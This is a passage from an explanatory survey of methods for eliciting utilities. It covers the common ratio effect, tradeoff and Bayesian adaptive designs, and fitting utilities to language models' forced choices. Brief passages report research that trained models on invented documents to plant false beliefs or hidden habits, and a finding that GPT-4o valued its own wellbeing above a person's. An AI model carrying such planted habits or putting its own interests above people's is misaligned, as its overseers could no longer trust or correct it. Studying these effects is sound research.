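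Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise distorts valuations too. If someone's utility is the square root of the payout and the large prize is $100, an 80 per cent chance of the prize has an expected utility of 8, so without errors she would answer $64 to both questions. If she misjudges utility by half a unit, up or down with equal probability, she answers $72.25 or $56.25 to the first question, an average of $64.25. In the second question, the 25 per cent chance multiplies the error by four, so she answers $100 or $36, an average of $68. Comparing the averages would suggest a common ratio effect in someone who has none. McGranaghan and colleagues had acknowledged that averages can mislead in this way.

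A safer method is to count how often the second valuation is higher than the first. In this example that happens half the time, as it should, if the two errors are independent, but the method can fail if they are related. Suppose each error is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1 after adjusting for the factor of four. If the second error is 0 whenever the first is −1, +1 whenever the first is 0, and −1 whenever the first is +1, the second valuation is higher two times out of three. This pattern is contrived, and Echenique and Tserenjigmid's proof that the count can give any proportion relies on similarly arranged errors. Their proof shows that the method needs an assumption about correlation, but not that the method misled McGranaghan and colleagues.

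Echenique and Tserenjigmid return to choices but require stronger evidence. The usual test rejects expected utility if people choose A over B more often than C over D. Their *strong test* rejects it only if people choose A more than half the time and C less than half the time, or the reverse. Additive noise can move a choice frequency towards 50 per cent but not past it. Under random expected utility even the usual test is sound, because every utility function that a person might draw ranks C and D just as it ranks A and B.

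They applied both tests to 143 experiments from a 2023 survey by Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues. The usual test finds a common ratio effect in 79 per cent of them. The strong test finds one in 41 per cent and the reverse effect in 7 per cent. If noise around expected utility explained all the results, the two effects should be about equally common. In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, the two were equally common, at 10 per cent each.

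The choice of prizes may explain much of the difference. Earlier experimenters mostly set the sure sum at between 75 and 100 per cent of the gamble's average payout, where a switch is most likely. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a chooser who distorts probabilities and shows the common ratio effect, and tested it on 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances. It switched from A to D in only 383 of them (10.5 per cent). An experimenter who tests a wide range of combinations will therefore find few switches even among people who violate expected utility. Testing only the combinations where switches are likely reveals little about how common they are overall.

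The strong test also has a weakness when each person answers only once, as in many of these experiments, because the result then describes the group rather than any individual. Echenique and Tserenjigmid grant that such data are useful only as far as the group's members share the same preferences. Suppose everyone maximises expected utility with additive logistic noise. Two thirds of the group mildly prefer A, the safer option, and take it 90 per cent of the time, while the other third practically never take it. In the first choice, 60 per cent of the group take A. In the second, those who mildly prefer the safer option take C only 63 per cent of the time and the others still almost never take it, so about 42 per cent of the group take C. The strong test would indicate a common ratio effect that no member of the group has.

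But with logistic noise and chances divided by four, any group of expected-utility maximisers in which 80 per cent take A must have at least 56 per cent taking C, however its members differ. Kahneman and Tversky found 35 per cent, which implies either a real departure from expected utility or a different kind of noise.

McGranaghan and colleagues also considered a more permissive model of noise, which requires only that people take the option they prefer at least half the time and lets that rate differ freely between the two choices. Most of the 143 experiments are compatible with expected utility under this model, but almost any other result would be too. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on choosers who distort probabilities, with 100 answers to each question. The permissive test detected the violation of expected utility in 3 of them, while the strong test detected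 it in 9,727.

McGranaghan and colleagues have since moved away from asking whether the effect exists everywhere. An abstract Caltech posted for a talk on their later work reported small but significant common-ratio preferences. The resulting paper, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), maps how preferences change with the prizes and their probabilities, and finds regularities that no leading alternative to expected utility explains.

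## Chained and adaptive questions, 1996 to the present

A researcher can avoid some assumptions about utility and probability by choosing questions in which the unknown quantities cancel. In 1996, Wakker and Deneffe proposed one such method, the *tradeoff method*, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*. It measures utility using an event, but the researcher doesn't need to know how much weight that event has in the chooser's decisions.

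### The tradeoff method

In one experiment, Wakker and Deneffe asked people to imagine that they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and had to choose between two operations. The table shows how many years they would survive.

| | Common operation | New operation |
|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 | 5 years | 2 years |
| Disease 2 | 6 years | x₁ years |

Each person wrote down the x₁ that would make the two operations equally good. The next question put that x₁ in place of the 6 years and asked for a new number, x₂, in the last cell. If s is the weight of disease 2, the first answer means that

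s × u(x₁) + (1 − s) × u(2) = s × u(6) + (1 − s) × u(5),

which rearranges to

s × [u(x₁) − u(6)] = (1 − s) × [u(5) − u(2)].

In the same way, the second answer gives

s × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − s) × [u(5) − u(2)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(6) as long as s is not zero. The weight affects how long the steps are, but not whether they are equal. Someone who values every year equally and gives disease 2 a weight of ½ will answer 9 and then 12 years. With a weight of ¼, she will answer 15 and then 24.

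The result is a set of equally spaced outcomes, like those Davidson, Siegel and Suppes looked for in the 1950s. They first had to find an even-chance event, but this method works with any event whose weight stays the same from one question to the next. Wakker and Deneffe told people only that about 66 per cent of older patients with these symptoms had disease 1, and that the figure was probably lower for the young.

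The tradeoff method also works for many people who violate expected utility. Suppose Bob values every cent equally but gives the better outcome of a coin toss a weight of only 0.1. He would find 10 cents for sure as good as a coin toss between nothing and a dollar. The *certainty-equivalent method*, which uses such sure sums to measure utility, assumes a weight of ½, so it would put the utility of 10 cents halfway between those of nothing and a dollar. If the tradeoff questions start at 10 cents on heads, with fixed outcomes of nothing and 1 cent on tails, Bob's first answer satisfies 0.1 × x₁ = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1, so it is 19 cents. His next two answers are 28 and 37 cents, and the equal steps of 9 cents are correct because he values every cent equally.

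However, the two fixed outcomes must both lie below all the sums being measured, or both above them. If the questions start at $0 and the fixed outcomes are $0 and 10 cents, Bob answers 10 cents and then a dollar. One of the gambles in the first question pays more on tails than on heads, so heads does not have the same weight in every gamble.

### Three methods, three curves

Wakker and Deneffe analyzed the answers of 41 of the 54 participants in the experiment on life duration. Starting from 6 years, the average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps become longer, so each extra year is worth less than the one before.

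The same people then answered two other kinds of question about the range from 6 years to their own x₄. In one, they gave the sure number of years they considered as good as an even-chance gamble. In the other, 20 of them gave the probability of x₄ that would make a gamble between x₄ and 6 years as good as x₁, x₂ or x₃ for sure.

| Utility between 6 years (0) and x₄ (1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
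| Tradeoff answers | 11.3 years | 17.0 years | 23.1 years |
| Sure years as good as a gamble | 10.1 years | 15.2 years | 21.4 years |
| Probability as good as the tradeoff answer | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

If people maximised expected utility, the first two rows of answers would agree and the probabilities would be 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. People looked more cautious in both kinds of question with a sure option than in the tradeoff questions. A second experiment, about investments, found the same for the probabilities, but the difference between the first two rows was not significant. Since the tradeoff curves for money and years were similar, Wakker and Deneffe attributed the greater caution about years of life to how people treat probabilities.

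The comparison has some weaknesses. The choices were hypothetical, the tradeoff questions always came first, and people filled in switching values instead of making forced choices. Sixteen people across the two experiments gave tradeoff answers with constant steps. They may have valued every year or every thousand guilders equally, or just added the same number each time to save effort.

### Utility first, probability second

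Once the utilities are known, a second set of questions can measure how the same person weights probabilities. Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, did this without assuming a formula for either. His first stage used tradeoff questions to find six equal steps, from x₀ to x₆. In the second, he looked for the probability p at which a person was indifferent between a sure xᵢ and a gamble giving x₆ with probability p and x₀ otherwise. With u(x₀) = 0 and u(x₆) = 1, this indifference means that

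w(p) = u(xᵢ) = i/6,

where w(p) is the decision weight of p. If someone is indifferent between x₃ for sure and a 66 per cent chance of x₆, her weight for 66 per cent is one half. An expected-utility maximiser would need only a 50 per cent chance.

Abdellaoui found that utility was concave for gains and convex for losses, and that the weighting curve was higher for losses than for gains. One formula he fitted to his data was w(p) = pʳ / (pʳ + (1 − p)ʳ)^(1/r), with r = 0.6 in one case. On that curve, a 10 per cent chance has a weight of 0.19, a 50 per cent chance 0.42 and a 90 per cent chance 0.70. Bleichrodt and Pinto (2000), in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function*, also measured utility first and weights second, but for medical decisions. They most often found a curve with the same inverse S shape, which gives too much weight to small chances and too little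 to large ones. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009) later introduced a method that measures the weighting curve through its midpoints and also works for events of unknown probability.

Random errors could produce an inverse-S weighting curve without any distortion of probability. Wilcox (2016), in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, shows that average certainty equivalents can look like probability weighting when people draw a new utility function for each answer. Suppose someone's utility is √x half the time and x² the other half. She is asked what sure sum she values as much as a given chance of winning a dollar. For a 10 per cent chance she says 1 cent or 32 cents, an average of 16. For a 90 per cent chance she says 81 or 95 cents, an average of 88. A researcher who assumed her utility was linear would infer weights of 0.16 and 0.88, although she weights every probability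 correctly.

The bias depends on which quantity people adjust. If the same person instead states the chance of a dollar that is as good as 10 cents for sure, she says 32 per cent or 1 per cent, again an average of 16. The researcher would infer that a 16 per cent chance has a weight of only 0.10, which is too little weight on a small chance. Abdellaoui's second stage used questions of this kind, so this sort of randomness would tend to hide an inverse S in his data instead of creating one.

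### How a mistake travels down the chain

Tradeoff questions are *chained*, because each answer becomes part of the next question. Suppose a woman has logarithmic utility and gives an event a weight of ½. The chain starts at $20 and the fixed outcomes are $5 and $10, so each correct answer is double the previous amount. If she carelessly answers $44 instead of $40 to the first question and answers the next two correctly, those two answers will be $88 and $176 instead of $80 and $160.

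| Step | Without the slip | With the slip | Utility the researcher assigns | True utility, from 0 at $20 to 1 at $176 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $20 | $20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $40 | $44 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 2 | $80 | $88 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 3 | $160 | $176 | 1 | 1 |

The error in dollars grows from $4 to $16, but the error in utility shrinks along the chain because the researcher always sets the last outcome's utility to 1. If Abdellaoui's second stage followed, the woman would say that a 36 per cent chance of $176, with $20 otherwise, was as good as $44 for sure. The researcher would record a weight of 0.33 for a probability of 0.36 and mistake her slip for a distortion of probability.

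Wakker and Deneffe expected errors to accumulate. If they are independent and equally large at every step, the ninth answer will have three times the error of the first, since independent errors grow with the square root of their number. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, calculated the effect on utilities once both ends of the scale are fixed. For step i in a chain of n steps, the variance of the error is

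i × (1 − i/n) × σ² / w²,

where σ is the size of the error in a single answer, in units of utility, and w is the weight of the event on which the measured outcomes depend. The error is therefore largest in the middle. With six steps, σ = 0.02 and w = ½, the standard deviation is 0.049 at the third step and 0.037 at the first and fifth. A step is 0.167 long, so the middle outcome could easily be off by a third of a step. Choosing an event with twice the weight would halve these errors.

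Blavatskyy recommends using a short tradeoff chain only to find a probability whose weight is ½. The researcher then uses this probability in questions about sure sums to find the outcome whose utility is halfway between those of the two ends, then the outcomes halfway in utility between that one and each end, and so on. Three rounds give eight equal steps in utility, so each outcome depends on at most three of these answers, plus the answers used to find the probability. In an eight-step tradeoff chain, every utility between the ends depends on all eight answers.

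The advantage appears only in long chains. If all types of question are equally prone to error, Blavatskyy cautiously estimates that the halving method is better with 11 or more outcomes when w is at most ⅓, but only with 19 or more when w can be as high as ½. Experimenters at the time used tradeoff chains of at most six. He also assumed that tradeoff questions cause at least as many errors as the others, but had only indirect evidence for this. Wakker and Deneffe found that people had more trouble understanding tradeoff questions at first, but expected this to change with practice.

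### Searching with forced choices

Asking people to state an indifference point is quick, but it is not a forced choice. Researchers can instead use forced choices to find the point by *bisection*, which halves the remaining range after each answer. Suppose a man finds a gamble between $0 and $100 exactly as good as $40. He chooses $50 over the gamble, so the point is below $50. The next offer is $25, and he takes the gamble. Three more correct answers, to offers of $37.50, $43.75 and $40.63, put the point between $37.50 and $40.63.

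If he slips on the first question and takes the gamble, the search moves to the range between $50 and $100. He then correctly takes the sure sum four times, and the search ends between $50 and $53.13. No later answer can correct the mistake, because bisection never returns to a range it has ruled out. A slip on the fifth question instead would have put the result between $40.63 and $43.75, which is only slightly wrong. If he has a 5 per cent chance of slipping on each question, he has a 23 per cent chance of slipping at least once in five answers.

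A result at the very edge of the range, after a run of identical answers, can be a sign of an early mistake. The researcher can then repeat the early question, but repeating every question would give up much of the speed of bisection. In *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations*, Bertani, Diecidue and colleagues save questions by using each answer to narrow the estimate of the whole weighting curve instead of a single point on it. In their experiment with 71 paid subjects, two complete runs would have taken 21 questions on average, compared with 25 for one run by bisection. The savings depend on the assumptions that utility is linear between €10 and €120 and that the curve belongs to a flexible family of rising curves.

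The basic procedure also treats every answer as correct. To catch mistakes, Bertani and colleagues suggest asking a few extra questions at the edges of the region where the curve should lie. If the new answers contradict the old ones, the researcher looks for the curve that best separates the two kinds of choice, though it must misclassify some. This requires no model of how errors arise, but it does not always work. In one demonstration, a simulated subject answered eight questions correctly and the rest of the search incorrectly. Three extra questions at the final edges exposed a contradiction and improved the curve. When the three questions were split between the final edges and those of earlier steps, they exposed no contradiction and the curve stayed the same.

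### Adaptive Bayesian designs

A Bayesian design never completely rules out any combination of utility and noise that the chooser might have. The researcher begins with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each combination. A computer then picks the question expected to reduce the uncertainty most, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each answer. In 2013, Olivier Toubia and colleagues published an adaptive design for measuring attitudes to risk and time. Jonathan Chapman, Erik Snowberg, Stephanie Wang and Colin Camerer later developed one they call dynamically optimised sequential experimentation.

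For a small example, suppose a gamble is as good as either $30 or $50 to a woman, and that she is either careful or careless. The four combinations are equally likely at first. If m is her indifference point and c is her noise scale, $5 if she is careful and $20 if she is careless, she takes a sure sum of z dollars with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(z − m)/c)).

The expected information from a question is the uncertainty about her answer now minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the researcher knew which of the four descriptions was true. If an answer has probability p, its uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when p is ½ and 0 when the answer is certain. An offer of $40 gives 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 bits. An offer of $80 gives only 0.07 bits, because she would probably take it under all four descriptions. The computer therefore offers $40.

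She takes it. The computer multiplies each prior probability by the probability of this answer, then divides by the sum of these products, 0.5. For the first description, the updated probability is 0.25 × 0.88 / 0.5 = 0.44.

| Indifference point and noise | Probability of taking $40 | After she takes $40 | After she also refuses $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30, careful | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| $30, careless | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
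| $50, careful | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| $50, careless | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

The probability that her indifference point is $30 rises from 50 to 75 per cent, but the probability that she is careless stays at 50 per cent, since one answer cannot show whether someone is consistent. If she then preferred the gamble to $60 (last column), at least one of her answers would have to be an error under all four descriptions, because she took $40 over the same gamble. The probability that she is careless would rise to 94 per cent, and the two indifference points would again be almost equally likely. Bisection would have ruled out everything above $40 after the first answer.

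These conclusions depend on the assumed model of error. If the researcher had assumed from the start that she was careful, an indifference point of $50 would have been 87 per cent likely after the same two answers, because a careful person is more likely to make two $10 mistakes than one $30 mistake. If the researcher had instead assumed a tremble, which makes 10 per cent of her answers wrong however easy the question is, $30 would have been 90 per cent likely. Refusing $60 would have been equally probable under both indifference points, so only her first answer would have distinguished them.

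More answers normally reduce the influence of the prior, but they do not correct a wrong model of error. An adaptive design can also make the fault harder to detect. The computer selects the questions that would be most informative if the model were true, so it may rarely ask the easy questions that would distinguish a tremble from additive noise. If every description in the prior includes a stable utility, the computer will return a stable utility even for someone whose preferences are circular. A researcher can guard against these problems by adding other descriptions to the prior, or by setting aside some randomly chosen questions and checking how well the fitted utilities predict the answers.

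## Fitting utilities to the choices of language models, from 2025

A language model can answer thousands of forced choices without tiring, so researchers have less need to get as much information as possible from each question. They can return to Thurstone's approach of the 1920s, asking about many pairs and finding the utilities that best account for all the answers together. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this approach for language models that several later studies have copied.

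### From answers to utilities

The outcomes are 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". Each prompt shows the model two of them, labelled A and B, and asks for the letter of the one whose implied state of the world it would prefer. Mazeika and his co-authors usually sent each prompt ten times. They also swapped the two outcomes and used the pooled share from both orders as their estimate of P(a,b).

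Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about, so a program chooses the pairs adaptively:

1. It compares every outcome with the same number of randomly chosen others and fits a first set of utilities.
2. Among the pairs it has not yet asked about, it looks for those whose fitted utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons.
3. It asks about a batch of these pairs, adding random ones if there are too few, then refits the utilities and returns to step 2.

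The paper's first author later said that the team asked about roughly 2n log n pairs for n outcomes. For 500 outcomes, that is between 6,000 and 9,000 pairs, depending on the base of the logarithm. He recalled that in early trials the resulting utilities correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 with those from asking about every pair.

The fit gives each outcome a mean μ and a variance. At each choice, the model is supposed to draw a utility for each of the two outcomes from a normal distribution and pick the higher one, so that

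P(a,b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(var_a + var_b)).

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which equals ½ at zero. If a horse has a mean utility of 1 and a kayak a mean utility of 0.2, both with a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.8), so the model should pick the horse 79 per cent of the time. If both variances were 2, that would fall to 66 per cent.

Letting the variances differ makes the fit more flexible than Luce's rule. For example, three outcomes might have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. Under the fit, the first is chosen over the second 99 per cent of the time and the second over the third 62 per cent, but the first over the third only 74 per cent. This violates strong stochastic transitivity. Weak stochastic transitivity always holds, because the outcome with the higher mean is chosen at least half the time. The fit therefore cannot represent a circular preference,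 and any cycles in the answers count as errors.

The zero and unit of these utilities are again arbitrary. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) had a model play several characters and fitted separate utilities for each one over 6,000 tasks. To put them on a common scale, it standardised each character's utilities before comparing how much the characters liked different topics.

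### Larger models answer more consistently

Mazeika and colleagues report results for 18 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 5 proprietary ones. Their appendix lists 33 models, all from 2024 or earlier. The open ones range from a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion, and the proprietary ones include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

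More capable models were more decisive, in that their choice probabilities were further from 50 per cent. Their preferences also contained fewer cycles, and for the largest models the probability of a cycle in a randomly chosen triple of outcomes fell below 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately.

Decisiveness alone would be weak evidence of a ranking, as the paper acknowledges. A model that gave a fixed answer to each question, with no relation between the answers, would be perfectly decisive but produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. A cycle rate below 1 per cent rules that out. It is also far below the 10 to 11 per cent that Davidson and Marschak found among their students, but they had built their triples from gambles of similar value. A random triple is easier to rank consistently because it might contain items as different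 as an asteroid impact, a kayak and a fall in global poverty.

The trend with size has more than one explanation. A small model that answers close to 50:50 will produce many cycles even if it has a ranking, so larger models may simply be better at understanding the question. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader proposed that models represent an assistant's preferences at every size and that the questions elicit those preferences better from larger models.

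Mazeika and colleagues trained *linear probes*, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. In the largest models, the probes accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This makes it less likely that the utilities are an artifact of the questions. It does not show that small models lack preferences, because probes may work better on larger models regardless of what they are trained to predict.

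The utilities of different models also became more similar as capability increased. The paper suggests that the models learn similar values from overlapping training data. Part of the rise could come from a decrease in random measurement error, which lowers the correlation between two sets of estimated utilities even when the true utilities are identical.

### What "noise" means for a language model

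A person's repeated answers can vary because of slips, close calls or changes of preference. A language model's answers to an identical prompt vary mainly because of the way a program picks its output. The model gives every *token*, a word or piece of a word, a score called a *logit*, and the program then draws one token at random, favouring those with higher scores. If the answer must be A or B,

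log-odds of A over B = (logit of A − logit of B) / temperature,

where the *temperature* is a setting that the experimenter chooses.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly an additive-noise model. The logits serve as fixed utilities, and the temperature is the size of the random error. For two options, the model reduces to Luce's rule. The table gives an example for two options whose logits differ by 1.

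| Temperature | Log-odds of A over B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The experimenter therefore sets part of the noise scale by choosing the sampling temperature. The rest depends on how far apart the model's logits are. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the option with the higher logit, so its choices reveal only a ranking.

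Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for most experiments. They also tried other temperatures on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the fitted means from different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. This shows that the ranking and rough spacing are stable, but a change of unit does not affect a correlation. The correlation would be exactly 1 even if halving the temperature doubled every difference in utility.

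Each sample starts with no memory of earlier answers, so the answers are independent and the experimenter avoids the problem that Davidson and Marschak had with repeated questions. Independence may fail for some models that companies run on their own servers. One critic found that GPT-4o mini's probabilities for a single prompt switched between two quite different values and stayed at one of them for several calls in a row. The first author had not seen this problem.

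Repeating a prompt, however, only improves the estimate of one fixed probability, and ten repetitions still leave that estimate imprecise. A model that picks the same option ten times out of ten might have any probability above about 0.74 of choosing it, so its log-odds could be 1 or 10. With an open-weight model, researchers can avoid this error by reading the probabilities directly. The probabilities still vary between prompts that ought to be equivalent, such as the same question with the options in the other order.

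### Always picking "A"

When two outcomes are close in utility, some models pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. GPT-4o tended to pick A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how indifference appears in a forced choice. If a model always picks A, each outcome wins in one of the two orders, so averaging over the orders gives each a probability of 50 per cent.

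In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. It picked the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, whichever option came first. With $3,000, it picked whichever option was labeled A. They also found that averaging over the two orders before fitting the utilities made them better at predicting new choices for a wide range of models.

These results fit indifference, but they also fit a model with a preference and a separate bias towards one letter. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the money over the car would be 1 if position had no effect, and that being option A adds 3 to an outcome's log-odds while being option B subtracts 3.

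| | Log-odds of choosing the money | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Money is option A | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.98 |
| Money is option B | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0.12 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Average of the log-odds | 1 | 0.73 |

If an experimenter asked ten times in each order, all twenty answers would be "A" about a quarter of the time. Yet the model would choose the money 73 per cent of the time if position had no effect. Averaging the probabilities across the two orders gives a log-odds of only 0.2, which is close to indifference. Averaging the log-odds recovers the true value of 1, because the position effects of 3 and −3 cancel.

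If position adds some amount to the log-odds in one order and subtracts the same amount in the other, the average probability is above one half exactly when the true log-odds are above zero. Averaging therefore restores the correct ranking under either explanation, so the better predictions after averaging are not evidence for one over the other.

It does not restore the correct spacing. The following table uses the same position effect of 3.

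| True log-odds | Apparent log-odds after averaging probabilities | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 27% |
| 4 | 1.86 | 46% |
| 6 | 3.72 | 62% |

Small differences in utility shrink much more than large ones.

An experimenter could test the indifference explanation by reading the model's probabilities while raising the sum from $1,000 to $10,000 in small steps. If the model is indifferent over the middle of this range, the averaged log-odds should stay near zero there. If it has a preference and also leans towards one letter, the averaged log-odds should rise steadily throughout.

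One test suggests that the difference can be large. A critic asked GPT-4o mini to choose between saving one person from a terminal illness and receiving $30. The model chose the money with a probability of 68 per cent when it was option B, but chose to save the person with a probability of 99.999 per cent when the order was reversed. Averaging the probabilities over the two orders gives log-odds of 0.7 in favour of saving the person, while averaging the log-odds gives 5.4. The exact figures are uncertain, because this was a single prompt and the first author got more than 95 per cent for saving the person when he tried it.

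Averaging log-odds requires the model's probabilities rather than sampled answers alone, since five answers of "A" out of five would give infinite log-odds. It also assumes that position has the same effect in both orders. A researcher could instead add a term for position to the fitted formula, but the same critic found that the leaning sometimes differed between questions, so a single term might not be enough.

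### What the exchange rates mean

The most widely discussed results of the paper were its *exchange rates*. Mazeika and colleagues asked about outcomes such as saving N people from a given country, then fitted a curve to the utilities for each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X.

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which their curves give equal utility. The paper reports that GPT-4o's exchange rate is roughly 10 lives from the United States to 1 from Japan, and roughly 10 Christian lives to 1 atheist life. It also reports that GPT-4o's utility is higher for its own wellbeing than for that of a middle-class American.

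An exchange rate does not depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale, because it is calculated from the point where two utilities are equal. But it depends heavily on the slope a_X. If two countries have the same slope a and their curves are a distance g apart, the rate is e^(g/a). A slope of 1 with a gap of 2.3 gives a rate of 10, and so does a slope of 0.2 with a gap of 0.46. If the noise term in the Thurstonian formula is 1, a model with the first slope and gap picks one Japanese life over one American life 99 per cent of the time, while a model with the second does so only 68 per cent of the time. The second model also picks ten lives over one from the same country only 68 per cent of the time. Its exchange rate is high because the number of lives has little effect on its choices.

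A later replication, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), includes a partial check on this. Within each country, religion or animal species, it measures how well the ranking of outcomes by fitted utility matches their ranking by number saved. A poor match would be a warning, but a good match shows only that the model ranks the numbers correctly, and the slope of utility against the number saved could still be very shallow.

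Readers of the original paper raised several objections online. One was that the phrase "willing to trade" suggests behaviour that nobody had tested. The phrase could mean that GPT-4o would recommend sacrificing ten Americans for one Japanese person in a war, or would accept ten times the risk of fatal accidents in an American factory. The evidence is a set of one-letter answers to short hypothetical questions. The first author replied that values about hypothetical situations still matter, just as it would be worrying to hear someone say he hates people from a certain country, even without evidence that he would harm them.

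Another objection was that the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" does not make clear that choosing one group means letting the other die. When the critic asked GPT-4o mini to explain why it had chosen $30 over a life, its answer treated the options as two pieces of news and did not mention that the person would die if it took the money. He then rewrote the questions so that each option stated who would be saved and who would die, and the preferences between countries and religions became much weaker.

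The first author answered that the team had meant the model to evaluate the state of the world that each piece of news implies, and that a different wording implies a different state. But the critic pointed out that this makes the exchange rates harder to interpret. News that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is good, but the same news about someone in the United States is less clearly good, because malaria is rare there and the case might mean an outbreak. A person could therefore prefer the news from Nigeria without valuing Nigerian lives more. The first author replied that the paper's questions mentioned only "terminal illness", which occurs everywhere. This weakens the malaria example, but it does not explain why the preferences shrank when the critic spelled out the consequences.

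The claim that GPT-4o is selfish has a similar weakness. In a smaller test on GPT-4o mini, the critic found that years of healthy life were worth much more when they went to "you" than to "you" described as an AI assistant. The model may not have taken the plain "you" to mean an AI.

He also noticed that the fitted utilities sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000. He doubted that the model had this preference, and suggested constraining the fit so that larger sums have higher utility. The first author attributed these errors to asking about only some of the pairs, and said that the sums usually came out in the right order when the team asked about all of them. He preferred an unconstrained fit because it lets a researcher see whether the utilities follow a logarithmic curve.

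He agreed that a model does not have a single utility function, and mentioned results in which exchange rates moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering. The figure of 10 to 1 therefore describes one model answering one kind of question without reasoning.

### Later fits

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked about every pair of scenarios, which avoided the problem of choosing pairs. A panel of experts had helped to draw up 48 principles for using AI in teaching. For each principle, Autenrieth wrote one scenario that followed it, one that was neutral and one that went against it, making 144 scenarios and 10,296 pairs. GPT-5.1 answered each pair ten times, five times in each order, giving 102,960 answers.

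Of 10,000 randomly chosen triples, 22 were cyclical. The fitted utilities ranked the two options correctly in 9,554 of the 10,296 pairs, or 92.8 per cent. Autenrieth calculated this figure on the same pairs used to fit the utilities, so it is probably too high, but only slightly, because there were about 36 pairs for every fitted number.

The design made much of the task easy. Two thirds of the pairs compare scenarios of different kinds, such as one that follows a principle and one that goes against a principle. If a model always ranked good scenarios above neutral ones and neutral ones above bad ones, but had arbitrary preferences within each group, three utilities, one for each group, would predict about 84 per cent of its choices, and only 2.7 per cent of its triples would be cyclical. GPT-5.1 did better on both measures, so it seems to have had a finer ranking than this, but its advantage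 over such a model is smaller than its advantage over random answers.

Most of GPT-5.1's exact ties probably came from an order effect, in which it picked the same letter every time. It split its ten answers five to five on 1,018 pairs. If it had been answering these close questions more or less at random, about 1,700 other pairs should have split six to four. But all the splits from six to four up to nine to one came to only 1,672 pairs.

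Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used utilities to measure damage. They trained models on invented documents to give them false beliefs or hidden habits, and wanted to know whether this also disturbed unrelated preferences. They made 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, read the answer probabilities directly, and gave every item the same variance of 1, so that

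P(a,b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √2).

Using one fixed variance for all items halves the number of parameters to estimate and ensures that the fitted choice probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. But if the language model answers erratically about an item, the fit can't represent this with a larger variance for that item, so the erratic answers distort the estimated means instead.

Nutter and colleagues' main statistic is *decisiveness*, the average of |2P − 1| over all 124,750 pairs. It is 0 if every choice is 50:50 and 100 per cent if every choice is certain. The table compares the original models with models trained in two ways. In the first, they trained the finished chat model directly. In the second, which they call grafting, they trained an earlier version and added the resulting changes to the finished model.

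| Model | Original | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

Nutter and colleagues interpret the falls as a loss of coherent preferences, but decisiveness also depends on the noise scale. Halving all the differences between logits during training would have the same effect as doubling the temperature. Decisiveness for a pair with log-odds of 1 would fall from 46 to 24 per cent, although the model's ranking would not have changed. Comparing the rankings before and after training would help to distinguish a loss of coherent preferences from a change in the noise scale.

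### What accuracy does not show

These studies usually judge a fit by its accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. In the strictest version, researchers measure accuracy on pairs they set aside before the fit. The 2026 replication held out 5 per cent of all pairs and fitted the utilities to a median of about 9,100 answers for each model and set of outcomes.

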